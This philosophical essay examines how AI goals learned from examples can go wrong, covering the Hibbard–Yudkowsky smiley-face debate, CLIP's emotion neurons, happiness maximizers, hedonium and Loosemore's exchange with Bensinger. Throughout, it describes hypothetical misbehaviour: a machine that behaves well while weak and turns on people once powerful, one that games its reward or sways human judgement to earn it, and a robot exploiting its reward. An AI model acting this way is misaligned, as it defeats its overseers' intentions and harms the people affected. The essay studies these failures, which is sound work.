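The loop would be easy to dismiss if replays added no experience at all. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. Under Unification, it makes no difference where or when the other brain exists, so an exact replay would add nothing, and the mind's whole future would amount to one experience.

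Bostrom rejects Unification, partly because it implies that making a copy of a brain in agony causes no further pain. He also points out that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state already exists somewhere by chance. If Unification were also true, nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

His other argument concerns evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will mismeasure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. A reading of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero is still good evidence because far more observers get the right answer than any particular wrong one. Unification counts each possible experience once, however many observers have it, so this explanation would fail.

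In an infinite universe, Unification is also useless to a defender of fragility, because every experience in a rich and varied human future would already exist elsewhere. That future would therefore add no more than the loop would.

But even if a repeated experience counts as two experiences, one can deny that the two are worth twice as much as one. Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, considers the principle that things count for less the less distinct they are. He supports it with Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence, in which history repeats itself exactly, over and over. If every repeat counted in full, it would matter enormously whether history recurs this way, and many people doubt that it would. Chappell also describes a groggy patient undergoing a long, painful operation. If nothing distinguishes one moment from the next, he thinks there is some reason to count four hours of it as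 no worse than two.

If repeats of a wonderful experience hardly count, repeats of torture should hardly count either. Chappell discusses the objection that torturing a billion people would then be no worse than torturing one. He replies that real victims have different memories and thoughts, and that intuitions are less clear about a billion exact copies of one mind. Parfit discusses views on which each additional happy life matters less than the last. He insists that additional suffering never matters less, and thinks that one can't plausibly discount only the good lives.

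The same test can be applied to the boredom story by having the mind replay its worst experience instead of its best. Anyone who thinks the trillionth replay of agony is as bad as the first needs to explain why the trillionth replay of joy is worth nothing. The reason may be that suffering is bad simply because of how it feels, while a good life also depends on how its experiences fit together. But this is a substantial ethical claim, and the boredom story depends on it but includes no argument for it.

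### Real objects and conscious subjects

Yudkowsky's two companion cases rely on other judgements. In the first, a mind enjoys feelings of discovery and friendship without the real things, and Yudkowsky's verdict that it has lost something is right only if more than experience matters. In the second, an unconscious optimiser makes real discoveries, and his verdict that it has lost everything requires that nothing matters without experience. A hedonist will reject the first verdict and accept the second. Anyone who agrees with both has to think that value requires real achievements and someone to enjoy them, and that neither is worth much alone. The verdict on boredom concerns how experiences relate to one another, so a person could accept or reject it whatever they thought of the companion cases.

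The mind with false feelings resembles a person in Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), which gives users any experiences they like while they float in a tank and believe everything is real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in. In *Hedonism reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) gives this objection as one of two main reasons for hedonism's decline, but argues that philosophers should take hedonism more seriously.

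Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked students to imagine learning that they had lived in such a machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. When he gave no details of their real lives, 46% chose to stay. That rose to 87% when they were told they were really prisoners, and was 50% when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

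Dan Weijers compared two versions of the question in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he asked people, as Nozick had, whether they would plug into an experience machine for life, 84% refused. Some gave reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as that the machine might break down. He also described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. When he asked what would be best for the stranger from then on, 55% chose the machine.

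The prison result alone proves little, because even someone who values reality highly might give it up to avoid prison. The other results are harder to explain if people simply care about reality more than pleasure. Many more people refuse to enter the machine than choose to leave it, which suggests that familiarity explains much of the original response. It doesn't explain all of it, since about half of De Brigard's students would have left the only life they knew.

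Neither researcher asked about repetition, but readers of the boredom story, like Nozick's readers, compare their own varied lives with something alien. In a reversed version, they would imagine that they had already lived today countless times and forgotten it. Few would conclude that today was worthless, though many might agree with Chappell that the earlier repeats had added little.

### A narrow target for some views, a different one for others

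Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures are even half as good as the best. In one of their examples, which resembles the boredom story, the future consists almost entirely of identical lives, each as good as possible for the person living it. If diversity matters morally, such a future could lose nearly all the achievable value.

They also give the opposite example. If only conscious experience matters, a future full of art, friendship and achievement may waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. A hedonist could then call the varied future the disaster, for the same reason that Yudkowsky condemns the loop.

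Many views even imply that the best future is repetitive. Suppose the value of a future is the sum of what its separate regions contribute, however large those regions have to be. Then some arrangement of matter yields the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement might be a planet with a history lasting whole epochs, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Someone who would welcome a billion copies of the planet but not of the sugar cube objects to repeating something so small, not to repetition itself.

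On these views, the target is narrow because the best arrangement may be far better than almost any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But a mind that judges single experiences as well as people do and lacks only boredom is well placed to find the best one. If the best arrangement is a single experience, the mind may hit the target by repeating it.

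Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a few views that put a ceiling on value and let many different futures come close to it, and they think these views have serious problems. For example, if good and bad cancel out before the ceiling applies, a future with a million galaxies of each is worth nothing, but adding one happy solar system could make it nearly as good as possible.

Their argument also supports the fragility thesis less than it seems to. A future that achieves a hundred-thousandth of what is possible need not be barren. As a comment in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real, and it could still be wildly better than the world today. The thesis therefore depends greatly on whether "almost nothing" means little compared with the best future or little compared with the present. On many views, the loop would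 be poor compared with the best future, but it might be an enormous improvement on the present if the mind's joy counts at all.

A narrow target is also not necessarily unlikely to be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

### Who should accept the verdict

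The moral theories divide as follows, assuming that the repeated experience is superb and that its subject is conscious.

| What the theory holds | Value of the repeated future |
|---|---|
| Pleasure is the only good, and it adds up | As good as any, if nothing else would produce more pleasure |
| Getting what one wants is good | Good for the mind, which gets exactly what it wants |
| Some pleasures outrank any amount of others | Possibly very high, depending on the experience |
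| Variety is one good among several, and they add up | Less than it could be, but well above nothing |
| Variety multiplies the value of everything else | Close to nothing |
| Exact repeats add no value | One experience's worth, which is almost nothing beside a varied future |

Yudkowsky needs the loop to be worthless, and only the views in the last two rows imply that it is. Both are respectable, and many people find the loop so bleak that they will count their reaction as evidence for one of them. But defenders of the last view have to explain why repeated agony matters, and defenders of the view above it have to explain why a complete lack of variety would cancel the value of joy rather than reduce it.

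Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how someone unsure which theory is right might average the theories' verdicts, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. Every theory puts extinction at zero and the best future at one. Someone who gives hedonism a 10% chance and otherwise thinks the loop worthless would then value it at 0.1, provided that the loop is the best future by hedonist standards. That is a great loss compared with the best future, but 0.1 is too much to call "almost nothing". The result depends on putting every theory on the same scale, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary. If much more is at stake on the theories that prize variety, hedonism's share of the average could shrink to almost nothing.

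## The smile maximizer and the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Hardly anyone defends a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley faces, because smiley faces feel nothing, whereas people can reasonably disagree about the value of a future that repeats one joy. Hibbard and Yudkowsky both thought such a galaxy would be a disaster, but they disagreed about whether a machine that had learned to recognise human happiness would ever produce one.

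### A goal learned from examples

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines emotions that would guide what they learned, above all an unconditional love for all humans. In his plan, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness, and engineers would hard-wire this recogniser into a stronger machine as its values. The stronger machine would also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values.

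He suggested adding measures such as health and wealth. He also warned against reducing everything to one number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die.

Work on such recognisers was already under way. In August 2001, KurzweilAI's *Program detects emotions in facial expressions* reported that researchers in San Diego had written software that recognised emotions by breaking expressions into 46 movements.

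The smile maximizer's goal was therefore learned from the start. Nobody in Hibbard's plan writes a rule like the outcome pump's "increase this distance", so the fact that engineers now train their systems on data is no reason to dismiss the story. But once the engineers fix the recogniser in place, it does the same job as the pump's future function. The stronger machine acts to bring about whatever the recogniser scores highly.

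### Would a superintelligence mistake a smiley for a face?

In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. In it, he quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether a machine built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected on several public mailing lists on 5 June. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers would be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and that smiley faces would not fool it.

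Hibbard put the point more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). He argued that Yudkowsky assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason".

The assumptions are compatible in the 2001 plan because its recogniser comes from simple machines and its planning comes from a far more intelligent one. The planner could fully understand the difference between smileys and people and still make smileys if the old recogniser gave them a high score. On 6 June, Yudkowsky made the related point that the machine is its code, so nobody gives it the code to review and return if it seems mistaken.

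Hibbard could avoid this problem by using a better recogniser, as his first objection suggests. On 12 June, Yudkowsky answered that accuracy was the wrong way to think about it. He distinguished between two abilities:

- **Discriminating** means noticing that two things differ. A computer can do this with two photographs by checking whether their pixels are identical.
- **Classifying** means deciding which things belong together. Nothing in the pixels settles this, because it depends on what the user wants the groups for.

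Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell smileys from smiles, but he denied that it would therefore classify them as its designers hoped. A network that learns to detect cloudy weather looks stupid if its designers wanted it to detect tanks, but a network that learned to detect tanks would look just as stupid if they had wanted a weather detector. People judge the network by its designers' purpose, which it was never given.

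Yudkowsky also argued that the correction would come too late. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody has a chance to tell it that these don't count. Once it can make them, it can make so many that they outnumber the people frowning at it.

This argument from timing is weak for smileys, because engineers can show a recogniser pictures of things that no machine can build yet. Hibbard pointed out that even simple networks can learn to tell smileys from human faces. Training the recogniser on a few hundred drawings labelled "not a smile" would probably prevent this mistake. Like the patches for the burning building, this protects only against mistakes that somebody has thought of.

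### The same examples, two different concepts

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between discriminating and classifying with a small set of labelled examples. He posted one version in the 2006 debate and another in *Magical Categories*. In the later version, a machine learns from three smiles labelled positive and from four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. It then becomes a superintelligence and encounters new things. Yudkowsky gives two ways of classifying them, and the rules at the top of this table are one way of describing each.

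| What the machine sees | Label in training | "A smiling person" | "Anything shaped like a smiling face" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four frowns | No | No | No |
| Two cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
| A new human smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, tiny factories | None | No | No |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | No | Yes |

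Both rules fit every training example and differ only on something the examples did not include. The 2006 version had dogs where this one has frowns, so the rule "any human face" would also have fit it. Adding frowns eliminated that rule, but many others still fit.

To show how many rules remain, Yudkowsky counts the possible concepts for a black-and-white image. The calculation is easier to follow with an image of 2 by 2 pixels. Each of the four pixels is black or white, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images. A concept here either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. Each label eliminates half of the remaining concepts, so after labels for ten of the sixteen images, 2⁶ = 64 are left. For each of the other six images, 32 of these concepts include it and 32 exclude it, so the ten labels give no information about those six.

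A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number almost 20,000 digits long, and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Even after a billion labelled images, half of the concepts that fit the labels would include any given new image and half would exclude it. A learner that treated all concepts as equally likely would need to see every possible image labelled before it knew the right concept.

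Any learner that goes beyond its examples must therefore favour some concepts over others before it sees any data. This preference is its **inductive bias**. For example, a learner may prefer simple rules, or rules that still give the same answer when an object moves a little to the left. Yudkowsky concludes that the choice between the two columns of the table depends on how the machine learns and is not a property of the data.

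The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to every concept. There are just as many ways to misunderstand "cat", and neural networks learned to recognise cats anyway. The calculation shows that success requires a suitable inductive bias, but not that machines will lack one.

### Human agreement and unnatural categories

Hibbard gave his best reply on 15 June 2006. He argued that people constantly rely on classifying things in the same way, and agree well enough to know what others mean. He thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if its training rewarded agreement with them. Some cases would be ambiguous, but a molecular smiley would not be, since nearly everyone agrees about what is human. Yudkowsky had objected that the phrase "recognizes as accurately as any human" implied that the right answer was in the data, and Hibbard agreed that "classify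 in the same way humans do" was better.

This is a good answer to the argument from the number of possible concepts. People learn what a smile is from a tiny share of all possible images, and they mostly apply the idea to new images in the same way. A machine trained on many human judgements might acquire whatever bias makes this possible.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calls the designers' idea of a smile an "unnatural category", one whose boundary depends on what they value. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard would exclude molecular smileys because he does not want his machine to make them. Yudkowsky thinks people draw such boundaries without noticing the values involved, so they underestimate how much a machine would have to learn.

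New technology can also raise questions that no earlier example could settle. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help a machine decide whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

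The Schiavo case supports Yudkowsky's argument better than his smiley-face example does. People disagreed about it even when they knew the facts, so there was no consensus for a machine to learn. A molecular smiley face is easier to classify, because a simple requirement that a living person be present excludes it. An actor who smiles on cue or a newborn who smiles while asleep would be harder to classify, but getting either wrong would not be catastrophic.

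Hibbard's answer also requires the machine to recognise agreement. If it learns only from judgements that people have already made, those judgements are one more set of examples. If it keeps seeking new judgements, it needs a rule for what counts as a person agreeing. Yudkowsky imagined the machine building tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" By then Hibbard had given up fixed recognisers for ones that kept learning from people, though Yudkowsky thought this made no relevant difference.

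### Did a network really confuse tanks with the weather?

Yudkowsky's main illustration of a learner with the wrong concept was a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified 100 photographs that they had kept back, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. All the researchers' tanks were photographed on cloudy days and all the empty forests on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

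Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that the neural net tank story might not have happened, and he noted in a later version of his chapter that he had found no first-hand report. The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for one and concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened.

The many versions that Branwen collected contradict one another on almost every detail. In one from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks appeared on the sunny day. In others, the network's mistake came from the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

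The story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky about a meeting he had attended in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one is known to have shown that he was right.

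Branwen suspects that the talk described work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Kanal later recalled that their system worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness. If Branwen has identified the right project, its researchers had probably guarded against the mistake it became known for.

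Similar mistakes do happen. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on one of his projects to recognise 54 classes of insects. Dietterich's student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The network became surprisingly accurate by using the bubbles rather than the insects to identify each class.

However, failures on new data are usually less complete than in the story. Branwen cites a 2011 comparison in which a car recogniser trained on one collection of photographs scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. That is a large drop, but the recogniser had still learned something about cars.

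Branwen also argues that larger and more varied training sets make crude shortcuts less useful, because a trick that works for tanks will not help with a thousand other categories. This weakens another of Yudkowsky's claims, that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake given the same examples. That may be true of 100 photographs, but a more powerful system would normally learn from far more.

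Branwen adds that a system in use tends to correct this kind of error, since its mistakes become new training examples. Hibbard's original machine would lack that protection, because its recogniser stops learning once the engineers fix it in place.

### Learning to win at chess

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also makes fun of the idea that a network could learn what "good" means from a few examples. He writes that one might as well program a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves and having it generate "winning" ones. People in the 1950s thought AI might be that simple, but they were wrong.

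Nine years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero did something close to this. It started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself. From these games, a neural network learned to estimate who would win from a given position and which moves were worth considering. AlphaZero then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Unlike the program in Yudkowsky's caricature, it produced its own games instead of studying a fixed collection, and it searched through possible continuations before it moved.

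The remark now looks wrong about what networks can learn from won and lost games, but it doesn't follow that they can learn "good" in the same way. The rules of chess determine the result of every finished game, including games unlike any that people have played, so when AlphaZero overestimated a strange position, it lost and received the correct label. No equivalent rules determine whether someone is happy. A closer comparison would be a network trained to recognise winners from photographs of their faces, which a stronger machine then used to choose its moves.

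### How image networks group smiles

Since the outcome depends on inductive bias, evidence from trained networks is relevant. In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines CLIP's artificial neurons, the units that respond more or less strongly to each picture, and reports dozens that each correspond to an emotion.

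CLIP's emotion neurons generally respond to people's faces and body language, animals, drawings and text. The neuron associated with happiness responds to smiles and also to pictures of words such as "joy". CLIP therefore groups things roughly as Yudkowsky feared, putting drawn and real smiles in the same category.

Other neurons in CLIP detect whether a picture is a photograph, a drawing or some other kind of image. So the network can tell a cartoon from a photograph while one of its neurons classifies both as happy, the combination that Hibbard found contradictory.

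Other networks group images differently. Goh and colleagues compared CLIP with an older image classifier that had a neuron for human faces, which did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The comparison is loose because this neuron detected faces in general, not smiles, but it supports Yudkowsky's claim that the grouping depends on how a network learns.

Yet CLIP's grouping matches how people use the word "happy", which they write under a cartoon as readily as under a photograph. CLIP seems to have learned the human consensus about which pictures show happiness, as Hibbard predicted a machine could. His plan needed a different consensus, about when somebody is happy. Engineers who wanted only living people to count would have to specify that distinction.

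This might not be hard to teach. Goh and colleagues built a simple classifier that used an average of only three CLIP neurons for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The right category was among its top five guesses 56% of the time. An engineer with suitable examples could probably combine neurons for "happy" and "photograph" in the same way. But a machine could print billions of photographs of happy people without making anyone happy.

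CLIP is also easy to mislead. When Goh and colleagues wrote the word "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, the network classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes such mistakes to neurons that "generalize across the literal and the iconic", and reports that handwritten notes often work too. If a strong optimiser used the happiness neuron as its goal, posters with the word "joy" on them might score as well as happy people, and they would be much easier to produce.

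Networks can form such groupings without training on pictures and captions together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons that respond to the meaning of images in a language model originally trained only on text. Changing these neurons' activity could remove a concept from the model's captions. The experiments did not concern emotions, but they make it less likely that CLIP's neurons are peculiar to one design.

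### When the smiles are real

Yudkowsky's essay ends by supposing that Hibbard solved all these problems, and that his machine counted exactly the human expressions he would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it would behave well, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had the power, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

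Wiring up faces to smile is a different mistake from counting molecular smileys as smiles. The machine that makes smileys has the wrong concept of a smile, whereas the one that wires up faces has the right concept but was given the wrong thing to maximise. A perfect smile recogniser would make the second machine more reliable at producing real smiles, but it wouldn't help the people smiling.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a version without the smileys in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine with the final goal "Make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. Bostrom calls this a **perverse instantiation**, meaning that the machine satisfies its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, John Danaher explains that the goal sounds harmless because people imagine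 a machine telling jokes, never considering the other ways to get a smile.

Bostrom's example differs from Hibbard's plan because the programmers state the goal in words instead of training a recogniser. The example shows that a correct understanding of the word "smile" would not be enough, whether the machine got it from a definition or from examples, but it cannot show that a learned goal would fail in this way.

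One could object that a paralysed face isn't smiling, because a smile has to express pleasure. Bostrom's machine would then also have the wrong concept. The two mistakes overlap here, but calling this one a mistake about concepts does not make it easier to fix. People who label photographs can judge only what they see, and a paralysed smile may look the same as a real one, so more photographs would not supply the missing information. Even ordinary expressions are unreliable evidence of what someone feels, as Goh and colleagues point out about CLIP's emotion neurons.

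Hibbard's plan has some protection against this because it includes voices, body language, health and predictions of future happiness. A machine that also valued health would have a reason not to remove anyone's face. But a strong optimiser could still fake or sacrifice whatever the measures failed to capture. Hibbard might also reply that he asked for happiness, and that smiles were only evidence of it. He would then need a way to train the machine on happiness itself, even though all of its examples are outward signs.

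The main replies to Yudkowsky therefore work against different mistakes:

| Reply | If smileys count as smiles | If real smiles are the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence can tell a smiley from a face | Does not help unless the scoring rule uses that knowledge | Does not help |
| Engineers can label smileys as negative examples | Prevents this case, but not ones that nobody foresaw | Does not help |
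| A machine can learn to classify as people do | Works where people agree, if the machine can recognise their agreement | Helps only if people judge happiness and have enough information |
| A machine that optimises weakly stays close to ordinary ways of getting smiles | Helps, because people are the usual source of smiles | Helps, because people usually smile when something pleases them |

Only weak optimisation helps with both, as in Yudkowsky's account of the machine's early years. Weak optimisation has the same limitation here as with the outcome pump, since Hibbard wanted a superintelligence to get results far beyond the ordinary.

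Branwen thinks that goals like this are a more serious danger than recognisers that mistake clouds for tanks. Better data can correct a recogniser, but when the reward itself is wrong, a better learner does more harm. One of his examples is a football robot that earned a reward for touching the ball. The robot recognised touches correctly, but it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate so as to touch it as often as possible.

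## Machines told to make people happy

Hibbard wanted people to be happy and treated smiles only as evidence that they were. Suppose engineers could give a machine happiness itself as its goal. A galaxy of smiley faces would then not count toward that goal. But the machine might still make people happy in ways they would refuse if asked, and anyone who objects has to name something other than happiness that the result lacks.

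In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes how such proposals move from smiley faces to pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally an order to do what the programmers mean.

The machine's behaviour depends on how its programmers define happiness. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider several definitions in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They report an emerging view among neuroscientists that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine that maximised this gloss might add it to everything people felt, or alter their brains so that lying still on the ground felt wonderful. If the definition covered any reward signal, including one in a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number.

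Other goals can go wrong in similar ways. A machine told to satisfy people's desires might change them instead, which could be easier because desires conflict both between people and within each person. A machine told only to minimise suffering could do so by painlessly killing everyone.

### Drugs, electrodes and hedonium

Some of these machines produce a stand-in for happiness, while others produce real happiness and sacrifice everything else. A drug that gave people lasting euphoria would make them happy, at least in the sense of feeling good, but they might lose their work, their friendships and their interest in the world.

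Electrodes are harder to classify. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a pedal. According to *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, rats in such experiments pressed until they died of exhaustion, unless experimenters stopped them. This shows that the rats wanted the stimulation, but not that they enjoyed it. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute desire to the brain's dopamine system and pleasure to "hedonic hotspots" in regions such as the ventral pallidum. If they are right, the "dopamine drip" in popular versions of the story might make people crave it without enjoying it much. The machine would then have maximised a proxy for happiness.

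**Hedonium** is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, who also named its opposite, dolorium, which produces pain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how a machine might make hedonium efficiently by running digital minds in a state of euphoria and leaving out memory, perception, language and anything else that pleasure does not require. It might also simulate these minds roughly, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share the same machinery.

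Each shortcut yields more pleasure from the same matter only if the machine's definition of pleasure is correct. If a shortcut removes the feeling, the machine fills the universe with something as empty as smiley faces, and its measurements will not reveal the mistake. *illusionists should try to build hedonium* takes the view that pleasure is a physical process, with no separate feeling to lose. Even on that view, somebody has to decide which processes count as pleasure.

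| Outcome | Does anyone feel happy? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular smiley faces | No | Happiness and everything else |
| Electrodes or a dopamine drip | Perhaps, though they may only produce craving | Most of ordinary life, and possibly pleasure |
| A drug that gives lasting euphoria | Yes | Most of ordinary life |
| Tiny minds with maximum reward signals | Only if such a signal feels like something | Existing people and everything else they value |
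| Hedonium | Yes, if the machine's definition of pleasure is right | Existing people and everything else they value |

### The exchange of May 2003

Three years before the dispute about smiley faces, Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about happiness on the mailing list SL4. Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one enforceable rule that would make a superintelligence safer. On 29 May, Hibbard proposed requiring any learning machine above a certain speed to start with human happiness as its only value. A trained recogniser like the one in his 2001 plan would define that value.

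Yudkowsky replied that a euphoria drug, which he called "euphoride", would satisfy this rule, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The mannequins raise the same problem as smiley faces, since nobody is happy, but the drug raises a different one because the people who take it may be happy.

Hibbard answered the next day that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions, rather than only reacting to immediate rewards. He said such a mind would learn to equate happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger, poor health and drug addiction.

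This is a good reply to the idea that the machine would hand out ordinary drugs, which often make people miserable later. But most of the things on Hibbard's list are causes of happiness, so the machine would value freedom and family as means to happiness. If it invented a drug that made people happier for life, with no craving or decline, the same model would lead it to recommend the drug.

Hibbard offered his own marriage as an example. He loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, yet he never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The recording would have done just as well if he had valued only the sound, but he also cared about her.

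Hibbard believed that simple values would grow into richer ones in any truly intelligent machine, as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. That may happen in humans, but he gave no reason to expect it in every machine. On 26 May, he had written that "Values and intelligence are independent", meaning that a machine could use unlimited intelligence to serve human happiness. If they are independent, greater intelligence will not by itself lead the machine to pursue freedom or family for their own sake.

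He also complained that Yudkowsky's objection would count against any goal defined by something observable. That is true, but Yudkowsky could accept it because he thought the problem was general.

### Hibbard's repairs

In 2004, Hibbard revised the plan in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, dividing the machine's learning into two layers. One layer learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and earns reward when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and earns reward when the first layer recognises that people are happy.

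People can then keep correcting the definition, which should rule out mannequins as long as the machine consults real people. It may not rule out the drug, because people who had taken it would probably agree that they were happy. The design is also circular, because the machine's idea of who is human determines whose agreement counts, and that agreement shapes the idea. If the machine mistook talking dolls for people, the dolls could confirm the mistake. The acting layer also has an incentive to influence people's judgement, because it gains whenever they accept an easier standard of happiness.

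Hibbard's next fix was to keep counting people after they died, at the lowest possible level of happiness. On a scale from −10 to 10, someone at −6 would fall to −10 by dying, so the machine would gain nothing by killing them. But this makes death as bad as the worst possible life, so the machine would have no reason to let a person in agony die, even if they wanted to. If the machine adds up everyone's scores and the dead count indefinitely, even a child who will have 80 happy years eventually lowers the total, so the machine would have a reason to prevent births unless it could abolish death.

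The rule about the dead also conflicts with another of his proposals. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) followed the philosopher John Rawls in asking machines to make the least happy people as happy as possible. He saw that a few inconsolable people might then keep the machine from helping anyone else, and he hoped that a superintelligence could console everybody. But the dead are inconsolable by his own definition. After the first death, the lowest score would stay at −10, and a machine that tried only to raise the lowest score would have no reason to help anyone alive. Ignoring the dead would bring back the motive to kill. To avoid both problems, the machine would have to raise the next-lowest score whenever it could not raise the lowest.

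In June 2006, Hibbard suggested averaging people's happiness so that the machine would not gain just by adding more people. Suppose 8 billion people have an average happiness of 6. Adding another 8 billion at 6 leaves the average at 6, but adding 72 billion at 10 raises it to 9.6. Averaging therefore still rewards a machine for creating extremely happy people, and it doesn't prevent hedonium if the machine counts blissful digital minds as people.

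He also wanted unhappiness to weigh more than happiness. If unhappiness counts triple, raising someone from −5 to 0 is worth 15 points, while raising someone from 0 to 5 is worth 5. The machine will concentrate on the people who need help most, but it can help them by giving them a sedative as well as by finding them a friend. As the extra weight grows, the machine comes to resemble Muehlhauser and Helm's minimiser of suffering. The rule about the dead would stop it from killing people, but not from preventing births.

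Hibbard's best protection against the drug was to replace immediate pleasure with long-term life satisfaction. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox that people who pursue pleasure fail to find happiness, while people with a purpose beyond pleasure succeed. The change rules out drugs that bring a brief high and later misery, but not altering someone's brain so that they remain satisfied with their life whatever happens.

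Yudkowsky dismissed a list of these repairs as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" without examining each one. That was unfair to several, which remove real incentives to kill or neglect people. But happiness is still the only goal under all of them, so the machine has no reason to protect a freedom that people would be happier without.

### Would the machine know that it was wrong?

In 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called such stories incoherent. His argument, with a fourth step that he added in a longer version, is as follows:

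1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning can fail. Its concepts are imprecise, its information goes out of date, and it often has to stop a search early.
2. When it proposes the drip, its programmers protest that they never meant this by happiness. Their protest is strong evidence that an error produced the plan.
3. If the machine goes ahead, it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
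4. A machine that ignored evidence like this would have done so throughout its development, and would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, had answered an earlier version of the argument in a 2013 LessWrong essay whose title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", became a slogan. A superintelligence may understand what its programmers meant better than they do, but that understanding affects its actions only if its goal refers to what they meant. Similarly, people can know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children and still use contraceptives.

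Bensinger also considered telling the machine to adopt better values once it was intelligent enough to work them out. He objected that programmers have to build this instruction into an early version of the machine, which does not yet understand it. They cannot use the later machine's intelligence to write the code that will produce that machine.

Loosemore said that Bensinger had misread him. His point was that if a machine failed to see that people should have some say in their own happiness, it would also miss the subtleties it needed to outwit anyone who tried to switch it off.

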